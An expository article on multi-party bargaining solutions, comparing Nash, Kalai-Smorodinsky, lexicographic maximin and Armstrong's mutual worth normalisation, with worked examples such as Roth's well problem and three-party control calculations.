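# Bargaining solutions with more than two parties: normalising utilities and maximising their sum

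## Bargaining problems, utility scales and the two-party methods

In a bargaining problem, several parties can all gain from acting together but prefer different outcomes. A buyer and a seller haggling over a house face one, as do governments negotiating a tariff. A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one outcome to every such problem. Theorists treat these rules either as predictions of what rational negotiators will agree to or as advice to an arbitrator.

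One family of bargaining solutions puts each party's utility on a common scale, fixed by a best case and a worst or default case, and then selects the outcome with the highest total. Most of the work on these solutions concerns two parties, for whom the best and worst cases are fairly easy to identify. With three parties, each faces a group whose members may or may not act together, and two of the parties may strike a deal that leaves out the third. Theorems have settled some questions about how much of the two-party procedure still works in this setting, but others remain open.

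### Feasible outcomes and the default

John Nash gave the problem its mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each party has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the party prefers higher numbers. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties can reach together, plotted with one axis per party. Lotteries make this set convex, because parties who can agree on outcome A or on outcome B can also agree to a lottery between them at any odds, which makes the whole straight line from A to B available. The default point, or disagreement point, lists the utilities the parties get if they do not agree. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the classical two-person problem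 with just these two objects, a closed, bounded and convex set in the plane and a point in it.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other feasible outcome makes one party better off and none worse off. Nearly all bargaining solutions select a Pareto optimal outcome, but there are usually many, and the parties disagree about which to take.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. If they fail to agree, the candidate does not join and both get utility 0. If they agree, the Union gets 1 − t and the candidate gets √t. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, so it prefers a certain tariff of one half (utility 0.71) to a coin toss between tariffs of 0 and 1 (expected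 utility 0.5). Every tariff is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps one side hurts the other.

### Why a bare sum has no meaning

The tariff that maximises the sum of the two utilities depends on how each utility is scaled, and the parties' preferences do not determine the scale. As Nash pointed out, if u represents a party's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b. For example, 1 − t and 2(1 − t) represent the Union's preferences equally well. The original sum, 1 − t + √t, is highest at a tariff of 1/4, but doubling the Union's utility moves the maximum to 1/16. If one instead triples the candidate's utility, the sum rises all the way to a tariff of 1, where the candidate gets everything.

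Changing the factor a can change which outcome has the highest sum, but changing the constant b cannot, because b adds the same amount to every outcome. Setting every party's utility to zero at the default point, as Nash did, fixes b but leaves the unit of each utility open.

A normalisation fixes the zero and unit of each party's utility scale. The usual kind takes a low and a high reference point for each party and divides the party's utility by the distance between them, the range. The party's weight in the sum is then one divided by its range. Doubling the Union's utility function doubles its range and halves its weight, so the outcome does not change. Economists call this property scale invariance. It makes the sum well defined, but many normalisations have it, and the choice among them determines how much each party counts.

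### Three solutions for two parties

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the choice of utility scale. Among outcomes that leave no party worse off than the default, it is the one with the highest product of the parties' gains over the default. Multiplying one party's utility by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the same outcome still has the highest product. In the tariff example, the product (1 − t)√t is highest at t = 1/3.

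Nash derived this rule from four axioms: Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry (if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same) and contraction independence. The last requires that if the parties would agree on an outcome, they should still agree on it when other outcomes are removed from the feasible set. His proof for two parties chooses units so that the outcome with the highest product becomes the point (1, 1). No feasible point can then have a sum above 2, because the line from (1, 1) to such a point would contain a point with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region with the line x + y = 2 as its edge. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution in that region, and contraction independence makes it the solution in the original set too. Roth later showed that the same solution follows if one replaces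 Pareto optimality with a strong form of individual rationality, which requires that every party end up strictly above the default.

The proof also shows that the Nash outcome maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain at the solution. These weights can be known only after finding the solution, whereas a range normalisation fixes the weights in advance.

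Critics have attacked contraction independence more than any of Nash's other axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with individual monotonicity, kept the other three axioms, and showed that the new set also leads to a unique two-person solution. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the other party's best attainable utility stays the same. The ideal point lists each party's best utility among feasible outcomes that leave nobody below the default. Their solution is the highest feasible outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their gains from the default to the ideal point. An impossibility theorem by Roth rules out the same result for three or more parties.

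In the tariff example each party's ideal utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the tariff at which 1 − t equals √t, about 0.38. Both utilities already run from 0 at the default to 1 at the ideal, so the tariff of 1/4 found above also maximises the sum of the range-normalised utilities.

| Solution | Tariff | Union | Candidate | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest normalised sum | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.250 | 0.375 |
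| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.244 | 0.385 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.236 | 0.382 |

The candidate does worst under the sum. Its utility rises steeply at low tariffs and then flattens, and beyond a tariff of 1/4 each further increase reduces the Union's utility by more than it raises the candidate's. The sum does not compensate the candidate for the uneven result. The differences are modest in this example but can be much larger in others.

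### The mutual worth solution

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another way to fix the scale in his 2013 post *Gains from trade* on the forum LessWrong. He thought the parties should add their utilities and jointly maximise the sum from then on. He objected that the existing scales ignored power, so a powerful party would not accept them.

Armstrong's example pairs a galaxy-spanning republic with a slug that owns at most one leaf. If each party's utility runs from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, the slug gets a sizeable share of the galaxy's production. In Armstrong's account, a party to a trade offers influence over its own decisions, so his remedy considers how much control of the other side's decisions would be worth. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the default point and 1 at that party's utopia point, the outcome when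 all the decisions serve its utility. If u is a party's original utility, d is its default utility and U is its utopia utility, the normalised utility is (u − d)/(U − d).

Controlling the slug would give the republic only one extra leaf, so the republic's utility range is tiny and its weight in the sum is huge. The slug's range is enormous, because controlling the republic would give it a galaxy turned over to growing leaves, and a single leaf therefore hardly registers in the sum. The total depends almost entirely on the republic's preferences. Armstrong called this method the mutual worth bargaining solution.

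An example from Nash shows the calculation with less extreme numbers. Bill and Jack can barter nine goods but have no money, and the utility of a collection is the sum of the utilities of its parts.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
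| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Without a trade, Bill has a utility of 12 and Jack has 6. If Bill controlled Jack's decisions, he would get all of Jack's goods and gain 22, while Jack would gain 10 if he controlled Bill's. To maximise the sum, one divides Bill's figures by 22 and Jack's by 10 and gives each good to whoever then has the higher number. The knife goes to Bill (0.27 against 0.20) and the hat stays with Jack (0.09 against 0.20). Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. He gains 12 and Jack gains 5, which also happens to be the Nash solution.

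Armstrong's utopia points are not quite the same as those in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as Kıbrıs defines it, although Armstrong wrote that they are. Kıbrıs's definition of the ideal point includes only outcomes that leave nobody below the default, and Bill's utopia leaves Jack with nothing. If Jack must keep at least his original 6, Bill can gain at most 18. Under the same restriction, Jack can gain at most 8.5. The two scales agree only in a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that drops the restriction.

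The mutual worth solution can also leave a party worse off than no deal. *Gains from trade* gives the example of an outcome worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other. Its total is positive, so the solution chooses it over the default if no other available outcome has a higher total. The default has a total of 0, so the chosen outcome must have a total of at least 0. Since neither party can get more than 1, neither can get less than −1, and the most a party can lose equals the most it could have gained.

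Armstrong defended the risk by considering a party that does not know whom it will meet and is as likely to face a given situation as its mirror image. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution it gets the same normalised utility h in both. Under mutual worth it gets x in one and y in the other, and since x + y is the highest available sum, the average of x and y is at least h. A commenter objected that x and y are in different units, because a party's range is small when it is the strong side and large when it is the weak one. Their average is therefore not the party's expected utility on any single scale. Armstrong replied that a party with sufficiently complicated values could meet both situations at both scales. The argument is still a heuristic at best, because a correct treatment needs probabilities over the unknown parties' utilities, as he conceded.

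The commenter Wei Dai also objected to the scale itself, using an example in which Alice and Bob have one unit of a resource each. Alice values every unit equally. Bob's utility rises one for one up to his first unit, then a ninth as fast until he has 1.9 units, and after that not at all. Control of Alice's share would raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, so the normalisation multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 units to Alice's 0.1. Armstrong agreed with the calculation. Alice and Bob are equally powerful in any ordinary sense, but the scale measures how little a party wants from the other side, and power is only one possible reason for wanting little. Wei Dai also noted that if both parties value resources linearly, everything goes to whichever of them started with slightly more.

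A party might therefore profit from pretending to want little. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013), Armstrong found the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and mutual worth solutions about equally vulnerable to such misreporting. A party that knows everyone's preferences can force almost any outcome it likes, provided that the outcome passes the solution's test against the default. It does this by declaring a utility for each rival outcome low enough to fail that test. This weakness gives no reason to prefer one of the three solutions to another, and bargaining theorists often set it aside by assuming, as Nash did, that the parties know each other's preferences.

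### Replacing the default with an anti-agent

The default point in this procedure comes from outside the procedure, and Armstrong considered it arbitrary. Later the same month he removed it in *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)* (2013). A party's best case is still an opponent who shares its utility function. Its worst case is an anti-agent, an opponent whose utility is the negative of the party's own. The party's anti-agent point is the utility it can secure against that opponent. Armstrong set this point at −1 and the utopia point at 1, then maximised the sum as before.

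The construction depends on a property of two-party zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game with finitely many moves has a single value that one player can guarantee on average and the other can prevent that player from exceeding on average. Suppose a party chooses between two rows and its anti-agent between two columns. The party's utilities are 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. Without randomising, the party can guarantee only 1 and the anti-agent can hold it only to 2. But if the party plays the top row a quarter of the time, it averages 1.5 against either column. An anti-agent that picks each column half the time also holds the party to 1.5, so the anti-agent point is 1.5.

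The outcome depends on each party's low point, because it enters the range, but not on whether that point is marked −1 or 0, since only the weights matter. In the barter example, an anti-agent in Jack's place would refuse to trade, so Bill's low point is the 12 he started with and the result is the same as before. If Jack could also destroy Bill's goods, an anti-agent would do so, which would lower Bill's low point to 0 and increase his range from 22 to 34. The knife would then be worth 6/34, or 0.18, to Bill and still 0.20 to Jack, so Jack would keep it. Bill's gain would drop from 12 to 6 and Jack's would rise from 5 to 7, although Jack would destroy nothing and need not mention that he could.

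Armstrong acknowledged this vulnerability to implicit threats. However, the solution needs no default and treats the top and bottom of the scale alike. The commenter owencb was unsure whether the vulnerability counted against the proposal, and suggested a hybrid in which each party plays as the other's anti-agent and the result serves as the default for the Nash solution.

### More than two parties

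Both procedures refer to "the other player", and Armstrong did not say what should replace that phrase when there are several. In the discussion under *Gains from trade* he wrote that he did not yet know the best way to normalise the utilities of multiple agents, and he ended the anti-agent post by calling the case of multiple agents the one most worth exploring. The older theory had no ready answer for the worst case either. Nash remarked in 1950 that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which covers games with any number of players, determined a value only for the two-person zero-sum game.

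Much of the work since then has stayed with two parties. Kıbrıs states the main solutions for any number of negotiators but proves the theorems behind them for two. Steinerberger's *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (2026) still considers two players, with the default at (0, 0) and both ideal utilities at 1, and measures how far apart two solutions can be on that scale. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes are never more than about 0.37 apart, while the outcome with the highest sum of utilities can be about 0.71 from either.

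Armstrong thought it even more important to ask whether the order in which the parties meet affects the result. If A and B add their utilities and then bargain with C as a single party, the scale for the second bargain depends on what control of C is worth to A and B's combined utility. If B and C merge first, the scales come from different comparisons, and the procedure does not guarantee that the final weights will be the same. The republic in his example is already a merger of many individuals' preferences. Armstrong hoped for a solution that would be stable when many agents merge in an order that none of them can predict, but he did not claim that mutual worth was that solution.

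## Gains measured against each party's best outcome

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is defined the same way for any number of parties. It is the last feasible outcome on the straight line from the default point to the ideal point. At every point on this line, the parties' utilities are equal if each party's scale runs from 0 at the default to 1 at the ideal.

This outcome is always Pareto optimal with two parties, but with three it can leave gains unused. In an example Roth published in 1979, the parties gain nothing.

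### Roth's three-party example

The numbers in the example fit a dispute over a well. A and B are neighbours who can afford to dig only one well, and each benefits only if it is on their own land. C benefits equally from either location. The utilities of A, B and C are (1, 0, 1) with a well on A's land, (0, 1, 1) with a well on B's land and (0, 0, 0) with no agreement. The parties can also choose by lottery, so the feasible set is the convex hull of these three points, which is a triangle.

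If p is the probability of a well on A's land and q the probability of one on B's land, the utilities are (p, q, p + q). Each party can reach 1 in some outcome, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires p, q and p + q to be equal, which happens only if p = q = 0. The solution is therefore to dig no well, although a coin toss between the two sites would give (1/2, 1/2, 1).

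Theorists often assume that parties can throw utility away, so that lowering anyone's utility in a feasible outcome produces another feasible outcome. For instance, C might agree to use the well only on alternate days. The highest outcome with equal utilities is then (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). No outcome is better for all three parties, because the utilities of A and B never add up to more than 1. But the solution is still not Pareto optimal, since C could have 1 without lowering anyone else's utility.

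This cannot happen with two parties. Suppose the highest outcome with equal utilities gives each party k, and another outcome gives one party more than k and the other at least k. If the utilities in that other outcome are equal, it is a higher equal outcome, which contradicts the choice of k. If they are unequal, a lottery between that outcome and the ideal outcome of the party that is behind can give both parties the same utility, above k, which is again a contradiction. The argument fails for the well because A and B are both behind C, and anything that raises one of them without lowering the other raises C by the same amount.

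### Why no other rule avoids the problem

Roth proved that no solution for three or more parties can share the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution's symmetry and restricted monotonicity and also always select a Pareto optimal outcome. Restricted monotonicity means that if the feasible set grows while the default point and the ideal point stay the same, no party ends up worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom for any number of parties because the line from the default to the ideal does not move, so its last feasible point can only move up.

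The proof compares two problems, one of which is the dispute over the well. The Pareto optimal outcomes of this dispute are those in which the parties are certain to dig, so p + q = 1 and the utilities are (p, 1 − p, 1). Any Pareto optimal solution therefore gives C a utility of 1, whatever it gives A and B.

The other problem's larger feasible set contains every outcome that gives each party between 0 and 1 and all three together at most 2. It includes the well problem's feasible set, because (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both have a total of 2. The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1). The larger set is symmetric, so a symmetric solution must give all three parties the same utility. Pareto optimality requires the total to be 2, so each party gets 2/3. C has therefore fallen from 1 to 2/3, even though the feasible set has grown and the default and ideal points have not changed. This violates restricted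 monotonicity, so no solution can satisfy all three axioms.

The same construction works for any larger number of parties n. In the small problem, one outcome leaves A with 0 and everyone else with 1, and another leaves B with 0 and everyone else with 1. The large problem allows totals up to n − 1. Everyone other than A and B gets 1 in the small problem but only (n − 1)/n in the large one. The proof doesn't work for two parties, because there is nobody other than A and B, and both problems are the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

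The proof uses symmetry only to divide the total of 2 equally, and the result holds without it. García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, showed that no solution for three or more parties satisfies both Pareto optimality and restricted monotonicity. A small change to the argument above shows why. Three parties who share a total of 2 cannot all have 1, so any Pareto optimal solution to the large problem gives some party less than 1. In the version of the well problem where that party is the one who benefits from either site, it gets 1, so its smaller share in the large problem violates restricted monotonicity.

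Favouring one party over another therefore doesn't help. Even ranking the parties strictly fails, with A taking as much as possible, then B taking as much as possible of what remains, and C coming last. In the well problem, A insists on having the well and C gets 1. In the large problem, A and B take 1 each and C gets 0. The theorem also applies to the Nash solution and to the highest range-normalised sum, since both are Pareto optimal.

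It is less clear that a good solution should satisfy restricted monotonicity. In the well problem, A and B cannot gain by making C worse off. In the large problem they can reach (1, 1, 0), where both get everything they want and C gets nothing. This improves their bargaining position against C without changing any party's best outcome, so a lower utility for C is not obviously unfair. The ideal point records only the best outcome for each party individually, so with three parties it omits what two of them could get together.

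Keeping the axiom requires a weaker form of Pareto optimality, which excludes only outcomes that every party could improve on at once. Some of the many rules that satisfy this weaker condition have a further defect. For example, a rule might raise A's fraction twice as fast as B's and C's and stop when A reaches its ideal. Once the outcome is (1, 1/2, 1/2), it stays there even if new agreements would allow B and C to have more. *Stagnation proofness in n-agent bargaining problems* proves that a rule can avoid this defect and still satisfy restricted monotonicity, scale invariance and the weaker form of Pareto optimality. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids the defect because its line leads to the ideal point.

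### Raising the lowest fraction first

The usual fix keeps the normalisation but drops the requirement of exact equality. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, illustrate the problem with three parties whose default is (0, 0, 0). Any one party can have 1 while the other two get 0, and the only other outcomes, apart from lotteries, are (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), so the third party loses 0.1 only because the others cannot also get 0.7. Each party's best outcome here leaves the other two with nothing, so the problem is not limited to cases where one party benefits whatever the others choose.

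The example becomes stranger if (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) is removed from the list and the parties cannot throw utility away. The highest outcome with equal utilities is then a lottery with a probability of 10/12 for (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and 1/12 each for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It gives every party 7/12, or about 0.58, although all three would be better off with (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) for certain. The lottery includes the two lopsided outcomes only to bring the third party's utility down to the level of the others.

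A more sensible rule makes the lowest fraction as high as possible, whether or not the fractions are equal. This maximin rule agrees with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two parties. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies it to machine learning, where the bargaining parties are groups subject to the same predictive model. With more than two groups, the rule may give several answers, some of them not Pareto optimal. For example, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) both have a lowest fraction of 0.6, so maximin alone does not choose between them.

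The lexicographic maximin solution, or leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest fractions, then the third-lowest, and so on, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) in Goel and Krishnaswamy's example and (1/2, 1/2, 1) in the well problem.

If the parties can throw utility away, one can also find the solution in rounds, as Driesen (2016) explains in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*. All the fractions rise together from the default until they reach the edge of the feasible set. At least one party can then gain no more, because if every party could still gain on its own, a lottery over their separate gains would raise everyone at once. Those who can gain no more keep their fractions while the rest continue to rise together. Each round removes at least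 one party, so there are at most n rounds. In the well problem, the fractions first stop at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), where A and B can gain no more, and C's fraction then rises alone to 1.

The solution is always Pareto optimal, because any change that helps one party and hurts nobody raises an outcome's rank. It is also unique, because if two different outcomes tied for first place, a coin toss between them would rank higher than either. The coin toss would give each party whose fraction differs between the two outcomes more than the lowest fraction that any of those parties has in either outcome.

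### Which axioms the repair keeps

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that the lexicographic solution is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and two further conditions. The first is a weaker form of Nash's contraction independence, which requires the agreement to stay the same when other outcomes are removed, but only if the ideal point does not change. The second is a version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's individual monotonicity for more than two parties.

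Under Imai's version, a party cannot lose when the feasible set grows, provided that the combinations of utilities available to the other parties stay the same. With two parties, this reduces to the original condition that the other party's best attainable utility stays the same. Driesen describes the axiom elsewhere as a guarantee that no bargainer can gain by destroying its own utility. The axiom does not protect C in the proof of Roth's theorem, because the combinations available to A and B change. They can both reach 1 in the large problem, which was impossible when they had to choose a site for the well.

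Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, found that the individual monotonicity axiom becomes much more powerful when it takes account of all feasible outcomes, including those that leave someone below the default. Chen used this to give another characterisation of the lexicographic solution for n parties.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies all five of Imai's axioms except Pareto optimality. The lexicographic solution satisfies all five, but because it is Pareto optimal, it must violate restricted monotonicity. It is also not continuous, though continuity is not one of Imai's axioms. A solution is continuous if small changes to the problem cause only small changes to the outcome. In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson (2022) defines continuity as requiring that when both the feasible sets and the default points of a sequence of problems approach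 those of a limit problem, the solutions approach the solution of the limit problem.

The well problem provides a counterexample. Suppose that the parties can throw utility away, and that they discover one new outcome, worth 0.51 to each of them. Under the old agreements, A and B can get at most 0.5 each if they are treated equally, and any lottery between the old agreements and the new outcome gives at least one of them less than 0.51. The lexicographic solution therefore switches entirely to the new outcome, and C drops from 1 to 0.51. As the new outcome's value to each party falls towards 0.5, the feasible set approaches that of the original problem, but C's utility approaches 0.5 instead of 1.

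| Feasible set, with disposal of utility | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|
| Well problem | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50, 1.00) |
| Well problem with (0.51, 0.51, 0.51) added | (0.51, 0.51, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.51, 0.51) |
| Each party up to 1, total up to 2 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) |

Each set in the table contains the one before it, and all have the same ideal point. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, nobody's utility falls from one set to the next. Under the lexicographic solution, C loses 0.49 so that A and B can gain 0.01 each. Parties rarely know exactly what is feasible, and a 2 per cent error in estimating what A and B can get could decide whether C gets everything it wants or about half of it.

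Goel and Krishnaswamy proved a result that defenders of the rule can cite. If some parties would prefer to switch to another outcome, the lowest fraction that any of them currently has is higher than the lowest fraction that the switch would leave to a party that loses by it. In the second row of the table, C has 0.51 and would like to return to (0.50, 0.50, 1.00), but A and B would then have only 0.50 each. However, the comparison ignores the size of the gains and losses, and anyone who cares about those will find it a weak defence of a trade of 0.49 for 0.01.

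Goel and Krishnaswamy used this property to design a game that leads the parties to the lexicographic solution without an arbitrator who knows their preferences, though the parties must know each other's. Each party proposes an outcome, and a branching series of choices then narrows the proposals. If everyone plays rationally at every stage, the lexicographic solution is the only possible result. The proof assumes that each party's favourite outcome leaves the others with no gain, as when people divide a cake. The well problem does not meet this condition, because C gains from both A's favourite outcome and B's. Goel and Krishnaswamy also note that groups of parties can prevent this result by coordinating their moves.

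### When one party leaves with its share

With three parties, two can reopen the agreement between themselves after the third has taken its share. Terje Lensberg's bilateral consistency axiom, which Driesen discusses, requires that any such pair would agree on the same division again. The Nash solution satisfies this axiom, but a solution based on ideal points can violate it.

Suppose three parties share a budget of 1. A unit of utility costs 1 for A or B and 1/2 for C, and no party's utility can exceed 1, so each party's ideal utility is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and lexicographic solutions both give each party 0.4, which uses up the budget. If A leaves with 0.4, B and C have 0.6 left. B can now get at most 0.6, but C can still get 1, which would cost only 0.5. Equal fractions of these new ideals give B about 0.33 and C about 0.55, so C has a reason to renegotiate.

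Driesen argues that C's calculation is misleading because A's departure has reduced B's ideal but not C's, so their ideals are no longer in the same proportion as in the original negotiation. He proposes applying the test only when the remaining pair's ideal utilities have shrunk in the same proportion. If C leaves with 0.4 instead, A and B have 0.8 to divide and each could get at most 0.8, so they again settle on 0.4 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and lexicographic solutions both satisfy this weaker condition, which he calls conditional consistency.

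Conditional consistency allows Driesen to drop symmetry. Combined with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, Imai's two remaining axioms and the requirement that every party gain something, conditional consistency gives a family of solutions that work in the same rounds as before but raise the parties' fractions at different rates. If A's fraction rises twice as fast as the others' in the well problem, the first round stops at (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and C's fraction then rises to 1. Unequal rates can reflect differences in skill, effort or commitment, which Driesen gives as reasons to abandon symmetry. The axioms do not determine the rates, so someone has to supply them. Armstrong's utopia point, by contrast, was an attempt to derive each party's influence from what the parties can do for one another.

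## What control over everyone else is worth

With two parties, the utopia point of the mutual worth solution is the outcome when one party controls the other's decisions as well as its own. With three parties, Armstrong's definition could mean that A controls B and C at the same time (full control), or that A controls B while C keeps to its default behaviour, and then controls C while B keeps to its own (pairwise control). The two interpretations are the same when there is only one other party, but they can produce very different weights when there are more.

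Armstrong's wording mostly suggests full control. *Gains from trade* describes a party's utopia as everything going exactly as that party wants. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) describes the solution's unit as the amount a party would pay to move from the default to controlling all decisions. But Armstrong also says that each side of a trade offers access to its own decisions. That idea fits pairwise control at least as well, since one party's decisions can be worth different amounts to different partners.

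### How the two kinds of control are related

Let g(A, B) be how much A's utility rises above its default when A controls only B. When A and B bargain alone, their mutual worth weights are 1/g(A, B) and 1/g(B, A), so A's utility counts g(B, A)/g(A, B) times as much as B's. Pairwise control applies this ratio to every pair in a larger group. Full control instead gives each party a single range, its gain from controlling everyone else.

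In the simplest case, utilities are additively separable, which means that a party's utility is a sum of contributions, one from each party's decisions, and that no contribution depends on what the others do. A party's range under full control is then the sum of its pairwise gains. Many of the results in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which concerns agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other, rely on additive separability.

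In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. If Alice spends x units on Bob's goals and Bob spends y, Bob's utility is √(2x) + √(2y). By default, Bob spends everything on himself and has a utility of √10, or 3.16. Control of Alice would add √20, or 4.47, however Bob spent his own units. If all the units spent on Bob instead went into one pool, his utility would be √(2(x + y)), and control of Alice would add only √30 − √10, or 2.31. Each unit in the pool adds less utility than the one before, and Bob's own 5 units would already be in it. For the same reason, control of two other parties would add less to his utility in the pooled case than the sum of what control of each alone would add.

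Control over everyone else can also be worth more than the pairwise gains combined. A commenter under *Gains from trade* imagined two people who can bring back a large treasure only if they work together. If the job takes three people, control of one other person is worth nothing, because the third still stays at home. Every pairwise gain is then zero, and the rate between any two parties is zero divided by zero. Full control avoids this problem because whichever party has it gets the whole treasure. Pairwise control therefore makes sense only where two parties can do something for each other without the rest.

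Under both interpretations, a party's utopia can leave others below their defaults, whereas the outcomes that define the ideal point cannot. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) scales the utilities of any number of parties from 0 at the default to 1 at each party's best outcome, then adds them. Peitler calls the list of best utilities the "utopian point" but considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the default, so the term refers to the ideal point, not Armstrong's utopia.

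### Parties with 2, 1 and 100 units

Armstrong did not publish an example with three parties. The example below and its variations are original calculations. A owns 2 units of a resource, B owns 1 and C owns 100. Each party's utility is the number of units it has, and by default they all keep what they own.

Without C, A would gain 1 unit of utility from controlling B, and B would gain 2 units from controlling A. Their weights are 1 and 1/2, so each unit of A's utility counts twice as much as a unit of B's.

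When C joins, A would gain 101 units from full control, B would gain 102 and C would gain 3. The weights are therefore 1/101, 1/102 and 1/3, or about 1.01 : 1 : 34. Under pairwise control, A still counts twice as much as B. A would gain 100 units from controlling C, and C would gain 2 from controlling A, so C counts 50 times as much as A and, by the same calculation, 100 times as much as B. The weights 2 : 1 : 100 fit all three rates.

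| Party | Units owned | Gain from full control | Relative weight, full control | Relative weight, pairwise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 101 | 1.01 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 102 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 3 | 34 | 100 |

The ideal point gives no scale here. One party can gain a unit only if another loses one, so nobody can rise above the default without pushing someone else below it, and every range is zero. Peitler avoids such cases by assuming that every party can gain in at least one outcome that harms nobody.

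Suppose the parties could produce 30 more units by cooperating. Each party's ideal gain would then be 30, and all three would have equal weights even though C owns 50 times as much as A. With full control, the ideal gains would be 131 for A, 132 for B and 33 for C, so C would count about four times as much as either of the others. Peitler handles differences in bargaining power separately, by multiplying each normalised utility by a further factor that has to come from outside the bargaining problem.

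### What a newcomer changes

Under full control, C's arrival reduces A's advantage over B from 2:1 to 1.01:1, even though A and B still own the same things and can do as much for each other as before.

As Treutlein notes, Armstrong's scale is meant to give a party credit for what it can do for the other. With three parties, C's ability to help B reduces B's weight relative to both A and C, so A gets undeserved credit for what C can do. C's ability to help A likewise gives B undeserved credit relative to A. Because C could give A and B about equally large gains, these gains far outweigh the difference between A and B.

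The effect can change who gets what. In Nash's barter example, Bill's range is 22 and Jack's is 10, so a unit of Jack's utility counts 2.2 times as much as a unit of Bill's. Suppose Sue joins them with a boat that Bill and Jack would each value at 30. She values it at 100 and wants none of their goods except the hat, which is worth 1 to her. Full control is now worth 52 to Bill and 40 to Jack, so a unit of Jack's utility counts only 1.3 times as much as a unit of Bill's. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it went to Jack before but now stays with Bill, even though Sue has no use for it and keeps her boat.

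A newcomer can also widen the gap between two parties' weights if they don't value its decisions equally. Suppose A gets only a hundredth of a unit of utility from each of C's 100 units, while B and C value everything as before. Full control is then worth 2 to A, 102 to B and 3 to C. A now counts 51 times as much as B, up from twice as much before C arrived, because A has little interest in what C owns. Another commenter under *Gains from trade* had warned that the mutual worth solution would encourage parties to make themselves care little about things they did not expect to affect. Under full control, such a change increases a party's weight relative to everyone, not only to the party whose goods it has stopped wanting.

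When everyone values a single resource linearly and the parties own T units in total, a party that owns r units would gain T − r from full control. That gain is its range, so its weight is 1/(T − r). A party with a share s of the total therefore counts 1/(1 − s) times as much as a party with almost nothing, which is 1.11 times for a share of 10 per cent, 2 times for 50 per cent and 10 times for 90 per cent. If nobody owns more than 1 per cent, nobody counts more than about 1.01 times as much as anyone else. In a group of a thousand where half own 2 units and half own 1, the richer parties count less than 0.1 per cent more than the poorer ones.

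With three parties, even a party with nothing to offer gets a substantial weight. Suppose first that D, who owns nothing, bargains with A alone. Control of D is worth nothing to A, so A's range is zero. As A's range approaches zero, so does D's weight relative to A's. But if D bargains with A and B together, the ranges are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for D. D now has a third of A's weight and two thirds of B's, despite being unable to do anything for either. Armstrong criticised the Nash solution because its result would be the same even if one party had no control over anything. Full control has a milder version of this fault when there are three parties.

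Armstrong wanted his slug to count for almost nothing against the galactic republic, but if every citizen of the republic bargained separately, the slug would count about as much as one citizen. Some readers may welcome this near-equality among many small parties as a form of fairness.

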